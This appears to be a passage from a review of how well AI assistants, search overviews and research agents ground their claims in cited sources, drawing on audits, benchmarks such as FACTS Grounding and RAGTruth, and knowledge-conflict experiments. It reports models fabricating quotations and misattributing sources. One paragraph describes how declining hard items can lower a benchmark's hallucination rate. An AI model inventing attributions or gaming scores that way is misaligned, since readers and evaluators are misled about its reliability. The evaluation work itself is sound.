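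In other cases the claim is true but the citation leads to the wrong document. The Finnish broadcaster Yle asked ChatGPT who the Pope was and told it to use Yle's reporting where possible. ChatGPT correctly said that Francis was elected in March 2013 and was the first Pope from Latin America, but it cited the English Wikipedia article about Yle for this. It also named Francis as the current Pope a month after his death. A reader who opens the link will notice the wrong citation at once, whereas spotting an overstated research finding takes a careful reading of the paper.

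Citing a page that never existed is a different problem from misrepresenting a real source. *Deep FinResearch Bench* describes a report that correctly said Synopsys had agreed to buy Ansys for $35 billion but cited a web address that the researchers could not find, even in a web archive.

### Google's AI Overviews

Google places AI-written answers, called AI Overviews, above its ordinary search results. The New York Times asked Oumi, a start-up that sells tools for building AI models, to test these answers. The newspaper's April 2026 article, syndicated in the Miami Herald as *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, reports two results that point in opposite directions.

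Oumi ran 4,326 searches based on SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of difficult factual questions with known answers. It ran them in October 2025, when Google's Gemini 2 model handled the most complex questions, and again in February 2026, after Google switched to Gemini 3. Accuracy rose from 85% to 91%. But according to the article, the share of correct answers whose links did not fully support them also rose, from 37% to 56%.

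*Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) describes how Oumi audited Google's AI Overviews. A program ran each search, took a screenshot of the overview, converted it to text and collected the cited passages. Oumi used OpenAI's GPT-5 to judge whether the overview answered the question correctly, and its own model, HallOumi++, to judge whether the cited passages supported each claim. Google's links usually point to a specific passage on a page, and Oumi analysed only overviews whose links all pointed to specific passages it could find. This left 1,609 overviews by Gemini 3.

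Of these overviews, 39% were correct and fully supported, 52% were correct but contained at least one unsupported claim, and 9% were incorrect. The overviews contained 4,876 claims, about three each, and the cited passages supported 67% of them. Between 52% and 61% of the overviews contained at least one unsupported claim, depending on how many of the incorrect ones did. If unsupported claims had been spread at random, the figure would have been about 70%, so they were somewhat clustered in the same overviews.

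Webb's account also shows that the comparison between the two models is based on far fewer than 4,326 searches, because Oumi could get checkable overviews from both models for only 158 questions.

| Overviews for the same 158 questions | Gemini 2 | Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and fully supported | 52% | 38% |
| Correct, with at least one unsupported claim | 37% | 56% |
| Incorrect | 11% | 6% |

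The 37% and 56% in the table are shares of all answers, although the article presents them as shares of correct answers. Among correct answers only, the share rose from about 42% to 60%. An increase this large is unlikely to be chance, but with so few questions, its size is uncertain by roughly ten percentage points either way.

Google called the study flawed. Its spokesperson, Ned Adriance, said that SimpleQA contains incorrect information and "doesn't reflect what people are actually searching on Google". The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* adds that OpenAI selected questions that at least one AI model had got wrong, so the error rate is bound to be higher than for everyday searches. Google prefers a version of SimpleQA that has fact-checked answers and about a quarter of the questions. Webb replies that Gemini models score within about three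 percentage points of each other on the two versions.

Google's objection to the answer key affects the accuracy figures but hardly affects the support figures, because HallOumi++ compared claims with the linked passages, not with SimpleQA's answers. The objection that the questions are unusual is more serious. Good sources may be harder to find for obscure facts, so people making ordinary searches may see fewer unsupported claims. It is less clear why unusual questions would make Gemini 3 look worse than Gemini 2, since both answered the same ones.

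Google could have criticized the study's judge model more strongly. Oumi used HallOumi++, its own unreleased model, in a study that advertises the company's technology, and the hand check that Webb describes covered only 25 accurate overviews. The judge made no false positive errors and about 3% false negatives in that sample, which is encouraging, but the overall error rate could be higher. Oumi also gave HallOumi++ only the linked passages. If a claim's support appeared further down the same page, the study would count the claim as unsupported, even though a reader who kept going would find the support.

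Accuracy and support can diverge because Oumi counted an overview as accurate if it answered the question correctly, but as fully supported only if the links backed every claim in it. An overview that gives the right date and adds two facts about the person's career is accurate, but it isn't fully supported if the links fail to back even one of the three claims. If Gemini 3 wrote more detailed overviews than Gemini 2, that could explain part of the change, but Webb doesn't report how many claims each model made in the matched comparison.

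A better model may also answer more questions correctly from memory. In Google's own tests, Gemini 3 gave incorrect information 28% of the time without search, so it must often have been right without retrieved pages. An overview can therefore be correct even when the search returns poor pages, and a better model can raise accuracy without improving how well the links support the answers. Google may also have changed how it searches or chooses links, and Oumi's data aren't enough to distinguish these explanations.

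In a related finding, Zyskind compared 22 models given the same papers. The more capable models were better at judging whether a research question was still open, but their ordinary answers differed more from that judgement. Improving one measure does not guarantee improving the other, so a buyer who looks only at accuracy scores could easily choose a system whose answers are harder to check.

### Tests by news organisations

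*When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, distinguishes between whether a source exists, whether it supports the claim, and whether it is adequate for the reader's purpose. The two best-known tests of AI assistants on news measure different items on this list, though they are often quoted together.

In March 2025, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University published *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, a test of whether eight AI search tools could identify an article from an excerpt. Researchers chose ten articles from each of 20 publishers and asked each tool for the headline, publisher, date and web address of every article, making 1,600 queries in total. They used only excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original article within the first three results.

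The tools answered more than 60% of the queries incorrectly, with error rates that ranged from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of its 200 articles, signalled doubt only 15 times and never declined to answer. Copilot was the only tool that declined more often than it answered. Of Grok 3's 200 responses, 154 cited URLs that led to error pages.

The 60% figure should not be cited as an error rate for AI citations in general, though it often is. The researchers gave the tools text and asked where it came from, so they did not test whether a cited page supports a claim. Some publishers also blocked the tools' crawlers, which may have made the right article impossible to reach, and the team ran each query only once. The test is better evidence about abstention, because a tool that could not find the article could simply have said so, and most of the tools rarely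 did.

The EBU and BBC study tested assistants in a way closer to ordinary use. In late May and early June 2025, journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 30 common news questions. They worked in 14 languages and rated 2,709 responses for accuracy, sourcing, context, added slant and separation of opinion from fact.

| Share of responses with a significant problem | Any kind | Sourcing |
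|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |
| All four | 45% | 31% |

Gemini accounted for more than half of the significant sourcing problems. Without it, the overall rate of such problems would be about 18%. In 42% of its responses, Gemini gave no link to a specific page, and in 54% it made claims about its sources that were wrong or impossible to verify, such as "according to CBC News" when none of the links it listed were from CBC.

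The study's instructions may have encouraged the false attributions. Each question began with a request to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, and EBU and BBC suggest that Gemini may have complied only by naming the broadcaster, without using its articles. People who ask a question without such a request might see fewer false attributions. The sourcing category is also broader than misattribution, since it includes responses with no sources.

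Quotations are a useful separate test because there is little room for dispute about whether the words match. Of the 1,053 responses that contained a direct quotation, 12% had significant problems with the quotation. Asked about a strike by refuse workers in Birmingham, Perplexity attributed a quotation to a city council spokesperson and cited a BBC article. The words are not in the article, and the BBC could not find them anywhere else. In the same answer, Perplexity reworded a real quotation from the union's leader but kept the quotation marks.

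The broadcasters have an interest in the outcome, because AI assistants compete with them for readers and the report recommends that regulators consider acting. Their journalists also knew which assistant had written each response. Still, they know their own reporting better than any outside judge, and the report includes enough examples to show what they counted as a problem.

The BBC had run a similar test on responses from December 2024. Between the two rounds, the share of responses the BBC tested that had a significant problem fell from 51% to 37%. The share with a significant sourcing problem fell to between 10% and 15% for every assistant except Gemini, which stayed at about 47%. The improvement is probably real, but its size is uncertain because the samples were small (362 and 237 responses) and the first round used paid versions of some assistants. The international figures have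 not been updated since October 2025, and Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still quoted them in July 2026.

### Deep research agents

Deep research agents search the web dozens or hundreds of times and write a long report with citations. The report is closer to an analyst's work than a search summary is, and it typically has far too many citations for a reader to check them all.

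Onweller and colleagues at the consultancy PwC ran the broadest audit of these citations in 2026. They gave 14 models the same web search tools and used 130 research questions. For each citation, they tested whether the link worked, whether the page was on the same subject as the claim, and whether it supported the specific facts. A language model made the last two judgements, after the team compared 50 to 100 of its verdicts with their own.

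| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 99% | 96% | 77% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98% | 92% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 84% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94% | 81% | 49% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 94% | 48% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99% | 87% | 39% |

Almost all of GPT-5.4's links worked, but the cited pages supported fewer than half of the claims tested. A reader who only glances at a few cited pages will miss this kind of problem, because nearly all links open and most lead to pages on the right subject. Newer versions within a family were not always better. Claude Opus 4.5 did much better than Claude Opus 4.6, and GPT-5.2 did better than GPT-5.4.

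The team then varied how many times an agent could use its tools. With a limit of two uses, the cited pages supported 79% of GPT-5.4's claims and 80% of Claude Opus 4.6's. With a limit of 150, those figures fell to 17% and 58%. Scores for links and relevance stayed above 92% at every limit. Onweller and colleagues attribute the decline in support to information overload, in which the model confuses facts from different pages as it reads more. That is plausible, but an agent that has read more may also write more specific claims, which are harder to support. More than half of GPT-5.4's decline came as the limit rose from two to ten, which seems early for overload in a modern model.

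Other audits of deep research agents give very different figures. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) summarises two of them. In DeepResearch Bench, a set of 100 expert-level tasks, citation accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. In DRACO, whose tasks come from real use of Perplexity, the best system scored 65% for citation quality. *Deep FinResearch Bench* found that readers could not use the citations to verify 10% to 20% of claims in financial reports.

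Onweller and colleagues took some of their questions from DeepResearch Bench, so question difficulty can't fully explain the low scores they reported. Their judge failed any claim whose facts were contradicted, missing or uncertain, and their rule for matching links to earlier sentences probably added failures. They also cut each page to 5,000 characters for the relevance test. If the same limit applied to the factual test, support further down a long page would have counted as missing. The ranking of models and the gap between relevance and support are therefore more dependable than the percentages.

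### Whether the search or the writing failed

Auditors of web assistants, like the researchers who tested the legal tools, usually can't see the text that the model received. When Google's AI Overview was asked what year the cellist Yo-Yo Ma entered the Classical Music Hall of Fame, it replied that there was no record of his induction, but linked to the organisation's own site, which lists him among 165 inductees. The search step may have given the model only part of the list, without his name, in which case the answer matched the text it received. Alternatively, the model may have received his name and missed it. The developer would need to fix the search in the first case and the model's writing in the second, but an auditor can't tell from the overview which of these happened.

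In a similar case, Google's overview gave 1987 as the opening year of the Bob Marley Museum, which opened in 1986. One of the three linked pages had no date, another was vague, and the third, a Wikipedia article, gave both years. The wrong year may have come from Wikipedia or from the model's training data. Webb acknowledges that Oumi had to assume what Gemini received, and that Google's system may use other parts of the linked pages, or sources it never shows. A model may also add citations after producing an answer, so a link that supports a claim doesn't prove that the claim came from that page.

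Auditors can inspect the internal steps of open-source systems. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) recorded what passed between the components of three deep research systems. In such a system, a searcher condenses web pages, a researcher writes notes from the results, and an orchestrator assembles the final report. The team compared each component's sentences with the material that component had received, and classed a sentence as a hallucination if the material did not support it. If the material did support it, they checked whether the component had relied on uncited notes, left out the citation or given an incomplete one.

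In Nvidia's AI-Q, the searcher made mistakes in 4% of the excerpts it took from single pages, but 62% of its sentences had a mistake when it summarised all the results of a search together. The rate was 71% for the researcher's notes and 31% for the orchestrator's sentences. Much of the error seems to come from combining documents, since the components that condensed one page at a time did well in all three systems.

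The team also traced errors in AI-Q's final reports to their origin and found that 85% began with the orchestrator. About 31% of the orchestrator's errors were hallucinations. The rest were citation mistakes, where the sentence matched the orchestrator's material but the citations were missing or inadequate. The exact shares are uncertain, because the results come from only 20 research tasks and the judge model agreed with human labels on 76% of 50 sampled sentences. But the results suggest that many failed citations in AI-Q's reports involved information that the system had found and reported faithfully before losing track of its source. Hirsch and colleagues could distinguish these errors from invented content because they had the logs. An auditor with only the finished report would have recorded both as claims that their citations don't support.

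## Benchmarks that give the model the right documents

Several benchmarks separate search failures from writing failures by leaving out the search step. They give the model a text that contains what it needs, along with a question or a request for a summary, and graders check the answer against that text alone. Any unsupported claim must then come from how the model read the text or wrote the answer. The results roughly estimate how often a retrieval-augmented system would still make unsupported claims if its search always found the right documents.

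### Marking errors by hand

In *RAGTruth*, Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024) had people mark unsupported text word by word. The models they tested date from 2023, so the error rates are out of date, but researchers still use the labels to train detectors and to test ways of repairing answers.

The team collected 2,965 inputs for three tasks. Each question-answering input was an everyday question with three retrieved passages, and each summarisation input was a news article. In the third task, data-to-text writing, the model had to describe a restaurant or bar from a structured record of features such as parking and wifi, plus up to three customer reviews. Six models responded to every input, producing 17,790 answers.

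Two people read each answer next to its source and marked the exact words that the source contradicted or did not contain. They agreed 91.8% of the time on whether an answer had an error and 78.8% of the time on which words to mark. The team added a third review when the two differed considerably.

In one of the errors, the passage said that 3D ultrasound scans work best between 20 and 32 weeks of pregnancy and that the best pictures come between 24 and 30 weeks. A model wrote that the best pictures come between 20 and 32 weeks, which is the range the passage gave for when the scans work best.

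Conflicts like this were less common than baseless additions, especially in question answering. Niu and colleagues counted an addition as an error even if it was probably true, and gave such cases an extra label so that other researchers could exclude them. Empty fields in the restaurant records caused some of the additions. When a record had no value for a feature, some models wrote that the restaurant did not offer it, even though an empty field means only that nobody recorded the answer.

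Overall, 43% of the answers contained at least one error. The share was about 14% for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and 66% for Mistral 7B, a small open model. The share also varied by task, with GPT-4 making errors in 8% of its news summaries and 28% of its restaurant descriptions.

### Leaving the judging to a model

The two best-known leaderboards use automated judges instead of people. Vectara, a company that sells retrieval software and a hallucination detector, has run one since 2023. Each model summarises the same articles, and the company's detector, HHEM, scores each summary from 0 to 1. Vectara counts a summary as hallucinated if its score is below 0.5. Vectara instructs the models to use only the article and not to infer anything, which is stricter than Rashkin and colleagues' definition of support.

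By late 2025, the leading models had similar scores. Vectara replaced its 1,000 articles with more than 7,700 new ones, which it keeps private. The new articles are up to 32,000 tokens long and cover fields such as law, medicine and finance. About half are complex, such as an extract from a chip manual on how pin settings determine where a device boots from. Rates of unsupported claims rose sharply on the new set, as Vectara intended, and were higher for complex articles and for long ones.

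Google DeepMind's FACTS Grounding uses more varied tasks. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,719 prompts written by people, half of which are kept private. Each prompt contains a document from the web, a request, and an instruction to answer from the document only. The documents average 2,500 tokens and, like Vectara's, can reach 32,000. One request is to summarise what a French hospital's study found about three kinds of complication in pregnancies after the age of 40. An answer fails if it contains any unsupported claim. The score is the share of answers that pass, after a deduction for evasive answers.

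Without the deduction, a model could score well by saying very little. If asked why a company's revenue fell in the third quarter, it could reply, "The company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue." The document supports that sentence, but the reader learns nothing about the cause. The judges therefore also check whether each answer meets the request and count it as a failure if it doesn't. In the first round, this lowered scores by one to five points and moved Gemini 1.5 Flash from first place to second.

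This filter misses most of the answers that don't meet the request. Jacovi and colleagues compared the three judges with human labels and found that each judge missed between 63% and 81% of these answers. The first version of the benchmark disqualified an answer only if all three judges rejected it, so it could catch at most about one in five of them.

The judges also make many mistakes about whether an answer is supported. In the same paper, they passed 32% to 56% of the answers that people had marked as faulty. They also scored their own answers about three points higher on average, so the benchmark uses judges from different companies.

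*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) kept the prompts and replaced the judges with Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5. The table shows how the new judges did on 320 answers that people had labelled. The first two columns of figures are calculated from the paper's precision and recall.

| Judge | Good answers it failed | Faulty answers it passed | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
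| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17% | 51% | 76% |
| GPT-5 | 27% | 32% | 72% |

About 79% of these answers were good, so a judge that passed every answer would have agreed with people more often than either model did, but it would never have caught an error. Cheng and colleagues chose their judges by a measure that gives good and faulty answers equal weight.

Changing the judges changed the scores a lot. LLM Stats' *FACTS Grounding*, which lists scores from the first version, gives 87.8% for a June 2025 preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro. With the new judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 74.2% on the same prompts. Mulakkayala and colleagues saw an even wider spread when three automated judges assessed the same set of repaired RAGTruth answers. The judges marked 65%, 71% and 98% of the answers as having errors. A score from an automated judge is therefore useful mainly for comparing models that the same judge has graded.

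Vectara has had trouble with automated judging too. In *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, Tamber, Bao and colleagues say they built a second leaderboard, FaithJudge, because of the limitations of current detectors. Its judge is a language model that sees human-labelled examples before grading a summary.

### The newest scores

The most recent FACTS Grounding result for a leading model is from March 2026, when the AI benchmark newsletter The Aggregate Digest listed GPT-5.2 in first place. The other scores below are from Cheng and colleagues' December 2025 paper, and most have a margin of error of about two points.

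| Model | Answers that passed FACTS Grounding |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 (March 2026) | 76.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9% |
| GPT-5 | 69.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.1% |
| Grok 4 | 54.7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 45.6% |
| o3 | 36.2% |
| o4-mini | 29.3% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model, had the lowest rate on Vectara's new set in late 2025, at 3.3%. Gemini 3 Pro, which Google had just released, was at 13.6%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Grok 4 were all above 10%. These models are older than GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, which *AgenticFinBench* tested, so the scores don't show how well the current leading models do.

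The best FACTS score, GPT-5.2's 76%, may be closer to perfect than it looks. If the judges failed good answers from every model as often as they did in the 320-answer test, a model that never made an unsupported claim would score only about 78%. This estimate is rough because the judges' error rates clearly vary from model to model. By the same arithmetic, a model with an error in every answer would still score about 42%, but o3 scored lower. Some of o3's answers may have lost points for evasiveness, which the arithmetic ignores.

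The choice of judges may also have helped Google and OpenAI, whose models take the first five places, but the effect is probably small. If a judge still favours its own company's answers by about three points, and only one of the two judges favours any given model, this would add one or two points to that model's score. That is less than the seven points between Claude Opus 4.5 and fifth place.

Error rates have fallen since 2023, but no benchmark has kept the same documents and judges long enough to measure the whole decline. In RAGTruth, human reviewers found errors in 8% of GPT-4's summaries of short news articles. The best model in Vectara's benchmark made errors in 3.3% of its summaries of longer and harder texts, but those errors were counted by a detector. In FACTS Grounding, the best model failed on 16% of prompts in January 2025 under the original judges, and the best in LLM Stats'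 later list failed on 12% under the same judges. Under the new judges, the best model failed on 26% in December 2025 and 24% in March 2026, a difference within the margin of error. This progress is slow compared with the same models' progress on other tasks.

Newer models were sometimes worse. GPT-5.1 scored almost 20 points below GPT-5, and Gemini 3 Pro scored five points below Gemini 2.5 Pro. But Gemini 3 Pro did better than Gemini 2.5 Pro on other tests in the same suite, answering 76% of factual questions correctly from memory, up from 63%, and 84% with web search, up from 64%. This is consistent with Oumi's finding that Google's AI Overviews became more accurate but less well supported after the switch to Gemini 3.

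### Whether reasoning helps

Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer, which makes them much better at mathematics and programming, but the first ones were worse at keeping to a document. Vectara's *Why does Deepseek-R1 hallucinate so much?* reports that DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 hallucinated in 14.3% of summaries, compared with 3.9% for its earlier model V3. Both figures are from the old, easier set of articles. On the first version of FACTS Grounding, OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini came last of nine models, with about 62% each, while GPT-4o scored 79%. Their successors, o3 and o4-mini, are at the bottom of the table above.

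Later results are mixed. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, also reasoning models, are near the top of FACTS Grounding. GPT-5 scored 24 points higher than GPT-4.1, which doesn't reason before answering. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) reports hallucination rates of 6.7% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 9.8% for an updated R1, compared with 15.9% for GPT-4o. On Vectara's new set, however, the well-known reasoning models all had rates above 10%, several times the leader's rate.

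So reasoning doesn't reliably reduce unsupported claims when the model already has the right document, and summaries by reasoning models have often contained more of them. Vectara's instruction not to infer may be part of the reason. A model that reasons at length about a text may be more inclined to add its own conclusions, and Vectara's rules forbid even sensible ones. This explanation is a guess, because the leaderboards compare whole models, which differ in many ways besides reasoning.

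### How scores can mislead

Many evaluation tools report a "faithfulness" score, and how they define it matters. In *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Bal and Puhan (2026) had GPT-4o mini answer 250 biomedical questions with each of five search methods, then without documents. They scored the answers with DeepEval, an open-source testing tool. Faithfulness was 0.978 without documents, higher than with any of the search methods (0.893 to 0.902).

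The answers written without documents were much less relevant to the question, scoring 0.287, while those written with documents scored between 0.658 and 0.701. The answers written without documents still scored high for faithfulness because, as Bal and Puhan explain, the tool checked only for claims that contradict the documents, and these answers had no documents to contradict.

A score can count the claims that the text supports, or it can count all the claims that the text doesn't contradict:

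$$\text{support score} = \frac{\text{supported claims}}{\text{all claims}}$$

$$\text{non-contradiction score} = 1 - \frac{\text{contradicted claims}}{\text{all claims}}$$

The invented answer about the port of Varna contained four claims. The two passages together supported two of them and contradicted one. The fourth, that Varna lies on the Black Sea, was in neither passage. The answer's support score is therefore 50% and its non-contradiction score is 75%. If the system had written the same answer with no passages, the support score would drop to 0% and the non-contradiction score would rise to 100%.

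Bal and Puhan call the 0.978 an artefact and warn against using faithfulness on its own. But the problem also affects their scores of about 0.9 for answers written with documents, which they take as a sign that telling the model to use only the retrieved passages suppresses hallucination. If the tool counts only contradictions, those scores don't measure baseless additions, which were the more common error in RAGTruth. They define faithfulness in their method description as support for every claim, so a reader who skipped the discussion of the 0.978 would probably misread the other scores.

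A model can also lower its hallucination rate by declining the hardest articles, because Vectara leaves refusals out of the rate. For example, a model that would make errors on 8 articles in 100 but declines 5 of those 8 has 3 errors in 95 summaries, so its rate drops from 8% to 3.2%. Vectara publishes the share of articles each model summarised, and its chart of the 25 best models includes only those that summarised at least 95%. The model in this example would just qualify, so a comparison of two models with close rates should include how many articles each one declined.

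Short source texts also make models look more accurate. The source texts in RAGTruth averaged 381 words. For news articles, the average number of errors per summary rose from 0.29 for the shortest third to 0.44 for the longest third. Source length made little difference in the other two tasks, perhaps because those sources were more structured. Longer answers also tended to contain more errors, and in question answering and summarisation the errors were concentrated towards the end of the answer. A low error rate on short summaries of short articles is therefore weak evidence of how accurate a model will be with a ten-page report.

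### What the design leaves out

Every FACTS Grounding prompt had to be a request that the document could answer. This keeps retrieval errors out of the test, but it also means a good model almost never needs to abstain. In real use, the search step may return an outdated policy, a case from the wrong court or nothing useful, and the model has to detect this. FACTS Grounding doesn't penalize a model for always answering, although the same habit led to many wrong answers in the Tow Center's test of AI search tools.

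Conflicting sources are also largely missing from these benchmarks. Vectara gives the model one article at a time, and FACTS Grounding gives it one document or a set of reviews. RAGTruth's restaurant reviews may disagree about the food, but none of these benchmarks tests whether a model reports that two sources disagree about what happened.

FACTS documents can be up to 32,000 tokens long, or roughly 50 to 80 pages, but the average is about five pages. Even the longest are short compared with a file of reports. In Hirsch and colleagues' study of Nvidia's research agent, much of the error seemed to arise when the agent combined documents. A benchmark that supplies one document at a time would miss most of those mistakes.

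The FACTS prompts also exclude requests that need expert knowledge, complex reasoning or a judgement about an author's tone or intent. The three benchmarks check whether the supplied text supports an answer, but not whether the model cites the right part of it, so a model could get a perfect score on all of them and still cite the wrong sources.

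## Experiments on why models depart from the text they are given

Experiments can show what caused an unsupported claim, which audits rarely do. Researchers change the text a model receives and measure how the output changes. They may remove the answer, alter a fact, move the useful passage, or paste words into the wrong passage.

### Answering from text that lacks the answer

Search often returns text that is on the right subject but doesn't answer the question. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested what models do with such text. They call a text sufficient for a question if a plausible answer follows from it. A person can apply this label using only the question and the text, so a sufficient text can still be false.

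For example, the text "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient to answer which country Ali lives in, because there is a Paris in Texas. If the text adds that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille at the weekend, it becomes sufficient.

The team labelled 115 pairs of questions and texts by hand, recording whether each text was sufficient. They chose hard cases, in which an insufficient text often mentioned the person or thing in the question. To label larger datasets, they gave Gemini 1.5 Pro the definition and one worked example. The model had to list the smaller questions it would need to answer, answer each from the text, and then give a verdict. Its verdicts matched the human labels in 93% of cases. A simpler check, whether the text contained the known right answer, matched in 81%.

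The table shows how four models did on the hand-labelled questions, 63 of which had sufficient text and 52 of which did not.

| Model | Sufficient text: wrong | Sufficient text: abstained | Insufficient text: correct | Insufficient text: wrong | Insufficient text: abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3% | 11% | 10% | 37% | 54% |
| GPT-4o | 13% | 5% | 23% | 15% | 62% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 14% | 2% | 10% | 40% | 50% |
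| Gemma 2 27B | 25% | 3% | 10% | 35% | 56% |

Joren and colleagues count only wrong answers as hallucinations. But a correct answer is also unsupported if no plausible answer follows from the text. With correct and wrong answers counted together, Gemini 1.5 Pro gave unsupported answers to 50% of the questions with insufficient text, Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 46% and GPT-4o to 38%.

Correct answers from insufficient text were much more common on three public question sets, where the leading models gave them 35% to 62% of the time. Some were lucky guesses on yes-or-no questions, and in others the model filled a gap in the text from memory. One question asked which role an actress from the film *Claudine's Return* had played in the sitcom *Married... with Children*. The text listed the film's actresses but not their television roles, so a model that answered correctly combined the text with something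 it had learned in training.

Supplying documents also made models abstain less. In one comparison, Gemini 1.5 Pro declined every question without documents and 19% with them. The share fell from 84% to 52% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 34% to 31% for GPT-4o. Much of this drop is intended, since the documents often contained the answer. But the models also answered many questions that the documents did not resolve, and Joren and colleagues suggest that the presence of any text may raise a model's confidence. The models are from 2024, so the rates are out of date, but the method of separating the two kinds of failure is still useful.

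### When the text contradicts what the model learned

A document can contain the answer to a question and still conflict with what the model learned in training. *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) tested whether models then follow the document or their training. The researchers collected 1,294 questions about drug doses, sports records, news, dates, names and places, each with a document that contained the answer. Each model answered first without the document, which showed what it had learned, and then with versions of the document in which the researchers had changed the answer by varying amounts.

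In one question, researchers asked GPT-4o for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation in adults with psychiatric disorders. Without a document, it answered 20 mg, a figure from its training. It answered 30 mg when given the original document, which listed that dose, and 45 mg when the researchers had changed the document's figure to 45 mg. When they changed the figure to 3, 12 or 300 mg, GPT-4o answered 20 mg again.

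Across the dataset, models adopted the altered value in a document less often the further it was from their own answer. They adopted it more often when they had assigned a low probability to their own answer.

When the document was wrong and the model's own answer was right, GPT-4o followed the document in 61% of cases and kept its own answer in 33%. Claude Opus, an Anthropic model of the same period, followed the document in 31% of cases and kept its own answer in 59%. When the document was right and the model's answer was wrong, each model kept its own answer in only 4% of cases.

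Wu and colleagues score answers by whether they are true, so they treat GPT-4o's 61% as the failure. A reader who wants to know what the documents contain would instead object to the 33%, because those answers are true but contradict the document. When a document is wrong, a system can meet both standards only by reporting what the document states and adding that this looks mistaken.

Models can also correct a text without saying so. One altered document gave Ivan Rybovalov's birthplace as "Simpsonsopolis". GPT-4o gave the correct answer, Simferopol, though it had answered Kharkiv when given no document. It seems to have recognised the real city from the garbled name. An analyst might welcome this correction, but would want to know that it had happened.

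Studies of newer models show that whether a model follows a passage that contradicts what it learned in training depends heavily on how the conflicting information is presented. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) compares two earlier results that look incompatible. Models ignored about 47% of contradicting passages in a 2021 study but followed about 96% in a 2024 study. Jeripity Venkata attributes the difference to how the passages were written. The 2021 researchers had swapped one name for another and left the rest of the passage describing the original person, which made the passage incoherent. The 2024 researchers had used fluent passages written to support the false answer.

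In Jeripity Venkata's test, the prompt contained one sentence with a false answer, followed by the question. Claude Sonnet 4.6 adopted the false answer 99% of the time and GPT-5.5 98%. In a second version, the model first answered the question from memory. The next message presented the false sentence as coming from a new source that disagreed, then repeated the question. The rates dropped to 85% and 84%, respectively.

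All five models kept their answers more often when the subject was popular. Llama 4 Maverick, the clearest case, adopted the false answer for 85% of obscure subjects and 54% of popular ones. Jeripity Venkata concludes that training has more influence relative to a document once the model has committed to an answer. This is plausible, but the second version also warned the model about the disagreement, and the warning could explain part of the drop.

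Instructions matter at least as much. In *FutureBench*, Lai and Huang (2026) built 3,629 questions about dated events and gave each one a true passage, a false passage and a passage that lacked the answer, all written by Gemini 3 Flash in the style of news. They compared two main prompts. In one, they told the model to use both the passage and its own knowledge, and to give the answer it believed correct when the two conflicted. In the other, they told it to check the passage's reliability and then either answer from the passage or abstain. The table gives the results for two OpenAI models, separately for events before and after the end of the models' training data.

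| Model and events | False answer adopted, own knowledge allowed | False answer adopted, passage first | Correct with true passage, own knowledge allowed | Correct with true passage, passage first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, earlier events | 42.7% | 74.8% | 92.3% | 62.5% |
| GPT-5.1, later events | 92.0% | 91.2% | 86.9% | 78.0% |
| o4-mini, earlier events | 33.9% | 87.0% | 85.8% | 64.2% |
| o4-mini, later events | 80.5% | 94.2% | 86.2% | 83.7% |

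When allowed to use its own knowledge, GPT-5.1 adopted 92% of the false answers about events it could not have learned about in training, and 43% of those about events it could have learned about. So its answer often depended on its training data, even though the prompt contained a fluent passage on the exact question. Lai and Huang, like Wu and colleagues, count resisting the false answers as a success.

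The prompt that asked for a reliability check made both models adopt more false answers about earlier events and reject more true passages, nearly always by abstaining. For example, when asked which caucus two members of Congress had tried to form in April 2021, o4-mini abstained if the passage correctly named the America First Caucus, but repeated the name "Freedom First Caucus" if a false passage gave it.

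To find out which part of the prompt was responsible, the researchers tested a version on 902 recent questions that told models to prioritize the passage but didn't ask for a check. Models adopted more false answers than under the prompt that allowed their own knowledge, so the rule to prioritize the passage raised the rate. Adding the check lowered the rate in all five models compared, but only partly offset the increase. Developers who tell a model to rely on the documents to get supported answers should expect it to repeat the documents' mistakes as well.

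### Long prompts and distracting passages

*Lost in the Middle* (2023) is the best-known study of how the position of the right passage in a prompt affects the answer. The researchers moved the document containing the answer to different places among documents without it. Accuracy was highest when the answer was near the beginning or end of the input and lowest when it was in the middle, according to the summary in *Lost in the Middle, and In-Between* (2024). The same thing happened in the purely mechanical task of finding the value for a given key in a long list. No model in the study used every position equally well.

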